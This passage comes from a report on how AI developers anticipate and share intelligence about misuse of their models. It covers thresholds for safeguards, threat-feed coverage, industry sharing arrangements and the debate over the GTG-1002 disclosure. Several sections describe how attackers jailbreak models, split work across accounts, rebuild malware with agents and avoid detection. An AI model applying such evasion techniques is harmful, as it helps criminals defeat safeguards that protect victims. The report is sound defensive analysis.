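The job adverts are weak evidence because a growing syndicate might hire more people and automate at the same time. The dating app has much stronger evidence, but it will be useful only if the app shares it before 10 February.

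The requirement also needs a threshold, which is the probability at which the decision changes. Suppose the identity check would cost the company $1 million in lost business and, if the fraud happened, would prevent $4 million of the $10 million that victims would otherwise lose. The check is worth its cost if the chance of the fraud is above 25%, because 25% of $4 million is $1 million. In general, the threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the losses it would prevent if the misuse happened. This calculation counts a dollar lost by a victim the same as a dollar of lost business, and whether to do so is for the managers to decide, not the analysts.

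The threshold helps analysts decide which signs to collect. If they start with an estimate of 15%, a single sign can raise it to 25% only if it is at least about 1.9 times as likely to appear when the fraud is coming as when it isn't. Repeat customers for a scam agent might be four times as likely, which would raise the estimate to 41%. An advert from an unknown seller might be only 1.2 times as likely, because sellers advertise AI products whether or not they work. That would raise the estimate to about 17%, so the advert isn't worth a week of the analysts' time.

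If the estimate stays below 25%, the company could release the agent with the check turned off but ready to turn on after the first confirmed case. The same signs would remain useful after release.

### Do security teams work this way?

Many security teams don't write down their intelligence requirements. The *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) covers 489 people who work with cyber threat intelligence (CTI). Their organisations had formal, documented requirements in 44% of cases and informal ones in another 35%. Executives contributed to the requirements at 52% of organisations, up from 33% a year earlier, but the intelligence team was still the most common contributor, at 87%.

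These figures may make ordinary companies look more organised than they are. The respondents included 191 people from companies that provide security services, and the report doesn't explain how SANS recruited respondents. It also doesn't compare the results of teams with and without formal requirements.

SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) summarises the latest survey, which covered 401 security professionals and included separate questions for 67 heads of security. Of those 67, 91% considered threat intelligence valuable, but only 26% said it significantly influenced their decisions. That is about 17 people, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be roughly 16% to 37%.

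The heads of security mostly wanted to know which software flaws attackers were exploiting (79%) and which methods particular attackers used (77%), both of which concern the present. Having executives set more of the requirements may therefore make intelligence more useful without making it better at anticipation. Most teams have fewer than four full-time staff, and Flare warns that supporting daily operations leaves them less capacity for forward-looking work.

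There is little evidence on whether requirements improve results, partly because many teams don't measure their results. In the *SANS 2024 CTI Survey*, 83% of organisations said threat intelligence had improved their security, but only 36% measured its effectiveness. If both figures cover the same organisations, more than half of those that reported an improvement hadn't measured it. Brown and Sfakianakis found that 55% were measuring effectiveness a year later, mostly by asking for feedback in meetings. Such feedback may not show whether a report changed a decision.

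Academic studies of practitioners have mostly covered other subjects. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 people from five organisations with dedicated intelligence teams about how they produce and share intelligence. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) interviewed senior staff directly involved with AI tools at four banks and two consultancies. Studies like these can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss, but their samples are too small to show whether teams with better requirements make better predictions.

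A large company could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly choose half of the questions its analysts receive and have someone rewrite them to specify a decision, a deadline and a threshold. Reviewers who didn't know which questions had been rewritten would then judge how often the answers changed a decision. With about 60 questions in each group, the company would have a good chance of detecting a rise from a quarter to a half in the share of answers that changed a decision.

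### What developers say their analysts do

Anthropic lists the steps of its threat intelligence work as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first step is to identify activity that is already happening, and forecasting isn't on the list. But Anthropic's undated job advert, *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*, says the duties include studying trends "to anticipate how AI systems could be misused". The company also seems to be dividing the work by type of harm. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that it was hiring analysts for financial scams, cybercrime, explosives and nuclear weapons, among other subjects.

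Some of Anthropic's forecasting takes place outside the threat intelligence team. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Before the launch, staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so they developed new ways to detect this and an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. This is anticipation in the sense used here, because the warning was specific and led staff to change the product in time. But the warning came from testing the tool, and Anthropic doesn't mention any study of what spammers were planning. It also doesn't say how many spammers later tried to use the tool, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the warning was.

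OpenAI is more explicit about forecasting. Its *Quantitative Intelligence Analyst*, another undated job advert, describes a team that provides intelligence by "monitoring, analyzing, and forecasting real-world abuse". Its *AI Emerging Risks Analyst* lists duties that include setting out "expected abuse modes" when the company reviews a new product before launch, which is very close to answering an intelligence requirement. A separate team, Preparedness, predicts what the models will be able to do, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*.

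Job adverts are weak evidence, because they describe what a company hopes new staff will do. OpenAI's publications on misuse are mainly case studies of operations it has already found. It has good reason to keep current forecasts private, since attackers could read them too. But it could publish them a year later along with what happened, so that outsiders could check how well its analysts forecast misuse.

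### A European duty to forecast

Under the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and to gathering information from beyond the model itself. The suggested methods include collecting intelligence from public sources, reviewing past incidents and forecasting general trends. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

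The companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. This is more demanding than most of the published forecasts of misuse, which gave no dates. However, they are estimating when a more dangerous model will arrive, not when it will be misused. The examples of general trends are also technical, such as the use of computing power and energy. A company could probably meet these commitments without predicting what fraud groups will do next.

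### From records of misuse to safety tests

The clearest example of threat intelligence shaping tests of a model is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues combined Google Threat Intelligence Group records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks with Mandiant's records of break-ins and a public database of major incidents. They then chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on how common and harmful each was and how much AI might help.

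Next, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used Mandiant's timelines of real attacks and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in historical cases. AI is most likely to change what attackers can do if it makes one of these demanding stages easy. The researchers then selected 50 hacking exercises that tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The exercises came from a private collection, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

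Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date, solved 11 of the 50. The more lasting finding is that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked how attackers avoid detection. Gemini succeeded at about 6% of the exploitation tasks but 40% of those that involved staying hidden. A developer that tested only exploitation would have underestimated how much the model could help an attacker.

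The emphasis on staying hidden was justified, since evading defences was the largest category in Anthropic's later study of banned accounts. Attackers have always tried to avoid detection, so this was not hard to predict, but the intelligence did draw attention to something other tests had missed.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the dataset of AI misuse covers activity by known state-backed groups from more than 20 countries, so it would tend to miss newcomers and ordinary criminals. The seven attack types also don't include scam conversations that last for weeks, though phishing is close. So the developer in the earlier example would need a different test, perhaps one in which its new agent talks to volunteers for a week, as in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

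### Looking for misuse that nobody asked about

Intelligence requirements direct analysts towards threats that somebody has already imagined. OpenAI prepared mainly for propaganda and then found that people were using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products. Written requirements could make this kind of mistake harder to correct. If a developer assigns ten analysts to fraud and none to stalking, it will probably find much more fraud than stalking, and its managers may take those figures as a reason to assign even more analysts to fraud the next year.

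A developer can reserve some of its effort for open-ended search. The analyst in OpenAI's advert is supposed to discover risks "before they are well-defined, measurable, or widely understood". In *Technical Intelligence Analyst*, OpenAI asks for experience with software that detects unusual patterns, including rare ones. Anthropic has a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, which could reveal a new kind of use without anyone searching for it by name. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, to find accounts whose activity looks harmful only as a whole.

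Reading accounts at random is a poor way to find rare misuse. If one account in 10,000 is involved in a new kind of misuse, an analyst who reads 1,000 random accounts has less than a 10% chance of finding a case. The analyst would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance, and might not recognise one case as part of a pattern. Software can process far more accounts, but a tool that sorts conversations into broad topics could easily put a rare new scam under "customer service emails". Open-ended search is therefore likely to work best for misuse that is new but already fairly common, such as the medical spam OpenAI found.

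Urgent questions will usually leave no time for open-ended searching unless someone reserves it. A team could set aside one day in five for searching, and write a requirement whenever it finds something worth following. After a year or two, the team could count how many serious cases came from searching and how many from the requirements, and adjust the time for each accordingly.

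## Sharing threat information between AI developers

A developer can also learn about misuse from a competitor that has already found it. Suppose one company bans a group of fraudsters on Monday, and on Thursday they open accounts with another. The second company gets two days' warning if the first shares what it knows on Tuesday, but if the first shares it three weeks after the ban, the fraudsters will already have had accounts with the second for 18 days.

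The best measurements of how well such warnings work come from conventional security, where companies have exchanged indicators of compromise for many years.

### What threat feeds catch, and how late

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators, such as network addresses that have sent spam. Some feeds are free, some are expensive, and some are only for members of a sharing group. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file hashes from December 2017 to July 2018.

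Researchers who compared threat intelligence feeds expected some overlap between those that claimed to list the same kind of threat, but found very little. For computers that scan the internet for machines to attack, 73% of the listed addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for computers that guess passwords and over 97% for the other four categories, which included malware and spam. The largest hash feed came from an exchange run by Facebook and contained 944,257 hashes. Fewer than one in 10,000 of them appeared in any of the other seven hash feeds.

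The researchers also measured how much the feeds missed. They used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them, and only around 10% of the larger scanners. Some of the scanners may have belonged to harmless researchers, whom a feed would rightly leave out, so the feeds may cover real attackers better than these figures suggest. Most of the feeds listed scanners a median of one to three days after the telescope recorded them, and the slowest feed took almost nine days.

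Expensive feeds also overlap little. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got access to two leading vendors' data because one of the researchers was an intern at a customer. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators.

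*Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds* (Griffioen, Booij and Doerr, 2020) examined 24 free feeds and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. Many of the feeds were biased towards certain countries, and blocking the listed addresses could also cut off many innocent users. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in the feeds they studied, so a company that automatically blocked every listed address would have disrupted its own staff's access to those services.

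One of the customers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed led the intelligence team at an oil and gas company. He said that other companies in the sector quite often warned his team before its paid vendors did. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that competitors facing the same attackers can be a better source of warnings than a vendor's general feed.

### Estimating coverage from overlap

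Low overlap between feeds suggests that each one covers only a small share of the threats. Biologists use the same logic to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch some more. If hardly any fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many fish.

Suppose a hacking group uses 1,000 domain names, and two vendors each independently find 77 of them, or about 8%. About six domains would be on both vendors' lists. That is 4% of the 148 domains they found between them, which matches the highest average overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found. Together, the two vendors would miss 85% of the group's domains.

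If two independent lists are equally long and a share *s* of their combined entries appears on both, each list covers 2*s* / (1 + *s*) of the total.

The two vendors probably aren't independent. If one mostly protects European banks and the other Asian ministries, they will see different domains, and the overlap will be small even if each sees half of all the domains. But some domains are easy to find, and both vendors will tend to have those, which makes coverage look better than it is. With lists of equal length and 4% overlap, we can be sure only that each vendor lacks 48% of the domains the two know between them. The telescope is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing two incomplete lists.

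This method doesn't work for AI developers because each sees only the accounts on its own service. Two developers' lists of banned accounts would hardly overlap even if both caught every offender. They would have to find out how many offenders use both services. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people, 300 of them also have accounts with a competitor, and the competitor has already caught 100 of those. Sharing the list would then reveal up to 200 more offenders to the competitor. If only 20 of the 1,000 used both services, it would reveal at most 20. Two companies could estimate this from a month of bans and use the result to decide whether a permanent exchange is worth the legal work.

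### Traces of model misuse and how long they last

Conventional indicators cover little of what an AI developer knows about an offender. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that AI needs new kinds of indicators, although they focus more on attacks on AI systems than on misuse.

The problem of measuring how similar something new is to a recorded indicator carries over fairly well from cyber threat intelligence to language model misuse. Sharing hashes of prompts wouldn't work, because two people who want the same phishing email will word their requests differently. Developers would have to share prompts in a form that lets others recognise a paraphrase. One way is to have a model turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. But both developers have to use the same model, and some of the original text can be recovered from the numbers.

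Existing databases of AI incidents do little to help developers share threat information. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Its standard fields include the date, the system, who was harmed and a description. Optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, are often empty. A developer could learn from an entry that somebody had committed fraud with a cloned voice, but couldn't use the entry to search its own accounts for that person.

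The table below lists what developers could share instead. The lifetimes are rough guesses based on how hard each item is for an attacker to change.

| What to share | Example | Probably useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The server that an offender's requests come from | Hours to weeks | Innocent customers may use the same address |
| Account and payment traces | A payment card behind several banned accounts | Days to months | The card or account may be stolen |
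| Prompt patterns | A recurring false story about why the user needs help | Weeks to months | The story may work on another model |
| Tool configurations | The set of programs that an attacker's agent can use | Months, or longer for a popular public framework | Legitimate security testers use the same programs |
| Techniques | Dividing an attack among several accounts | Years | Too general to identify anybody |

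How quickly developers need to share threat information depends on how long it stays current. Suppose half of the addresses on a list go out of use every week, and half of the techniques every year. After the 20-day delay that Griffioen and colleagues found, 14% of the addresses would still be in use, compared with 96% of the techniques. A quarterly report would be good enough for techniques but nearly useless for addresses.

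Some addresses last much longer. In three of the malware feeds that Li and colleagues studied, over 40% of the entries had already been in the feed about two years earlier. Either the attackers kept the same servers or nobody had removed outdated entries.

AI agents that automatically rebuild malware, as GTG-20006's did, could make a list of file hashes useless within a day. An agent can't produce a valid payment card or a verified phone number as easily as new code, so account and payment traces may become more valuable relative to hashes, except when attackers use stolen accounts.

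### Who shares what in late 2026

AI developers share threat information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models (including jailbreaks), threats to models, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop biological weapons. It defines threats as attempts to access a model without permission or to manipulate it. This definition clearly covers a jailbreaker, but probably not a romance scammer who pays for an account and asks for friendly messages. Members may still exchange information about scammers in other ways, but the agreement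 mainly concerns large-scale dangers rather than everyday fraud.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not give the number of warnings exchanged, the delays, or an example of one company catching an attacker with another's help. The Forum could publish the number of warnings and the delays without revealing anything sensitive. Outsiders would know far more if it reported, for example, that members had exchanged 200 warnings in a year with a median delay of two days, and that 30 of them had led to a ban.

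A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share signs of Chinese companies copying their models by training on the outputs. Companies have more commercial reason to cooperate against copying than against fraud, because the victims of fraud are usually somebody else's customers.

In January 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and flaws in AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House's AI Action Plan then called for three government bodies to set up an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Many industries already have such a centre, where members pool information about attacks. By February 2026, the AI centre was still the subject of "ongoing policy dialogue", and a CISA official knew of no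 completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

In July the White House said it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about software flaws (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The same day, Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argued for an AI "threat fusion center". In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026).

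| Arrangement | Status | Published evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Operating since March 2025 | A general statement that members have shared information and that it helped |
| AI-ISAC | Under discussion in February 2026, with no completion date | None from the February update |
| White House coordination group | Announced in July 2026 | None at the announcement |
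| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Planned in August 2026 | None at the announcement |
| Direct sharing between individual organisations | In use | Several named cases |

Direct sharing has the best documented results. For example, tips from Meta and SentinelLABS helped OpenAI act against a pro-Russian propaganda operation and the AkiraBot spammers. Anthropic also says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The published cases don't show how many tips led to no action, since companies have little reason to write about those.

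### An American law that keeps expiring

Companies in the United States have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 when they exchange threat indicators. A Congressional Research Service briefing explains that the Act authorises them to share indicators with the government and one another. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, from the law firm Hunton, reports that the Act also protects companies from some lawsuits and limits how regulators can use what they share.

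The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want the next one to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach it to the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that a long renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would briefly extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

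A lapse removes the protections for sharing but doesn't make sharing illegal. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, written after the Act first expired, advises companies to keep reviewing their practices while the Act's future is uncertain. A company whose lawyers have to repeat this review every few months will probably share less, or more slowly.

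However, the Act concerns threats to the security of computer systems. That includes an address used in a network break-in, but probably not a romance scammer's script or a propagandist's fake persona. Developers may therefore have had little legal protection for sharing information about fraud and propaganda, even while the Act was in force.

Other protections are getting weaker too. The US Department of Homeland Security recently set up a new council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but left out the liability protections of its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Executives had relied on those protections when they discussed incidents in front of competitors. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asks for clearer protections.

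### The missing indicators in the GTG-1002 report

Developers also hold back information because it could help attackers. Criminals could use a detailed description of a jailbreak that was shared so other companies could test for it. A list of warning signs would help competitors look for them, but offenders could learn from it what the developer can see. Developers may also withhold prompts because they can contain personal details about the user or a victim.

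Anthropic drew public criticism in November 2025 for describing the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 without publishing any indicators of compromise. The Stack, a technology news site, collected the complaints. A security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report would normally contain, including domain names, file hashes, the attackers' tools and the matching ATT&CK techniques. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for another suspected Chinese group that used language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Indicators would have let outsiders check part of Anthropic's account, although they wouldn't have settled the argument about its motives.

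Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had privately given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. He didn't say when the company did so or whether any recipient had found an intrusion as a result, so his answer is hard for outsiders to assess.

The case for secrecy was stronger in September than in November. During an investigation, publishing an address prompts the attackers to abandon it. But by the time of the report, Anthropic had banned the accounts, so the attackers knew they had been caught. Most of the addresses would also have been out of use by then. If half of the remaining addresses went out of use each week, only 0.4% would be left after eight weeks. A company could still search its past records for the old addresses to find out whether the group had been in its network. Publishing them in November would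 probably have done Anthropic little harm and helped a few organisations.

Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, asked for prompts, code samples and details of where the operation failed, so that defenders could learn from it and anticipate what comes next. These are riskier to publish than indicators because attackers could learn from them too. If Anthropic had explained at which step Claude most often invented passwords, the next group would have known where to add a check. A developer can therefore address Beaumont's complaint about missing indicators by publishing old addresses fairly freely, but should be much more careful about meeting Easterly's request for details of what went wrong for the attackers.

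Anthropic did reveal some of what it could see when Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These details helped persuade readers that the operation was Chinese, but they also showed other groups that their working hours can give them away. A group that uses agents can easily schedule them to run at night.

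Anthropic's September 2026 report was more open. It lists indicators for GTG-20006, names seven pieces of malware the group used, and gives aliases for one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The company hopes this will help other developers recognise similar patterns. But malware names are mostly useful to people who defend networks. Another AI developer would learn more from account traces and prompt patterns, which companies are least likely to publish.

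### Private channels and who gets left out

Sharing threat information privately keeps it from attackers while it is still useful. Bouwman and colleagues note that commercial threat intelligence vendors usually vet their customers so that attackers can't see what has been detected.

Secrets get harder to keep as the group grows. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, a group of six has about a 6% chance of a leak, and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. This is a good reason to keep the most sensitive details in a small group, but a small group leaves out many developers. The Forum's six members don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company. An attacker who loses an account with a member can go to a company that never received the warning. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, so small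 companies will have to wait longer.

For open-weight models, a list of criminals' accounts would mainly help the cloud companies that host the models for customers. The developers themselves most need information about jailbreaks and techniques before they release a model, but other developers consider that information the most dangerous to share.

The Open Secure AI Alliance favors more openness. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders should test systems together and turn their discoveries into protections that everyone can use. This is persuasive for defensive software and for flaws that have already been fixed, but less so for a jailbreak that still works on millions of downloaded copies of a model. Publishing such a jailbreak helps attackers immediately, and users may never update their copies.

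### Delay, redaction and signs without methods

When a developer can fix a weakness, it makes sense to delay the public report until the fix is ready but tell competitors privately at once, because their models may have the same weakness. For example, a company that needs six weeks to retrain a model against a jailbreak can publish the details in week seven. If it told competitors nothing before then, any with the same weakness would be unprotected for those six weeks. Delaying the report, for however long, doesn't protect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

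Developers can redact details that others don't need. For example, a developer could describe the false story an attacker told without giving the wording, or replace email addresses with hashes so that another company can check for matches. Ordinary hashes give weak protection, because anyone with a long list of email addresses can hash them all and compare. Better cryptographic methods let two companies find the entries their lists share while learning almost nothing about the rest. But both approaches require an exact match, so an attacker can avoid detection by registering a new address, which takes a minute.

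A developer can also share the signs of an attack without revealing the method. For example, it might give other companies a list of payment cards to look for, but not explain how the cardholders got round the safeguards. This is often enough to find the same attackers, but it won't help another company stop anyone else who discovers the method. The receiving company also has to trust the sender, because it can't check the reasoning behind the list.

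Mistakes can spread through such lists. Suppose one developer bans 500 accounts and is right about 95% of them. If five competitors copy the list, 25 innocent people will lose access to six companies' models. Some of them may be victims of theft, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from another company. An analyst who later sees the same name on six lists may mistake this for six separate findings. A competitor should therefore treat a shared name as a reason to investigate the account, and record where the name came from.

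Privacy law makes it especially difficult to share early warnings. Ideally, developers would compare suspicions before any of them had proof, because an attacker may do a different part of the work with each company's model. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an offender, and a warning sign appears for 20% of offenders and 2% of everyone else. A company with a million customers would see it in 200 offenders and about 20,000 innocent people. Sending those names to competitors would be very hard to justify under European law, which requires companies to share no more personal data than they need.

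Now suppose that three companies have the same million customers, and each watches for a different, independent sign of this kind. If they use the cryptographic method to reveal only the people on all three lists, they will get about 16 names, half of them offenders. That is a reasonable number to investigate, but it leaves out 992 of the 1,000 offenders. Requiring at least two signs would find 104 offenders, along with about 1,200 innocent people. Sharing faster wouldn't avoid this trade-off, so the companies would need better signs.

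Competition law is a further obstacle, because regulators worry when rivals exchange information about their customers. A shared list of banned users could look like an agreement not to serve certain people, particularly if some of them were building a competing product. The 2015 Act exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, but only while the Act is in force, and the exemption probably doesn't cover most fraud. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure that members comply with antitrust law. A small company exchanging names directly with a rival would have to pay for that legal work itself, and might reasonably decide to wait for the published report instead.
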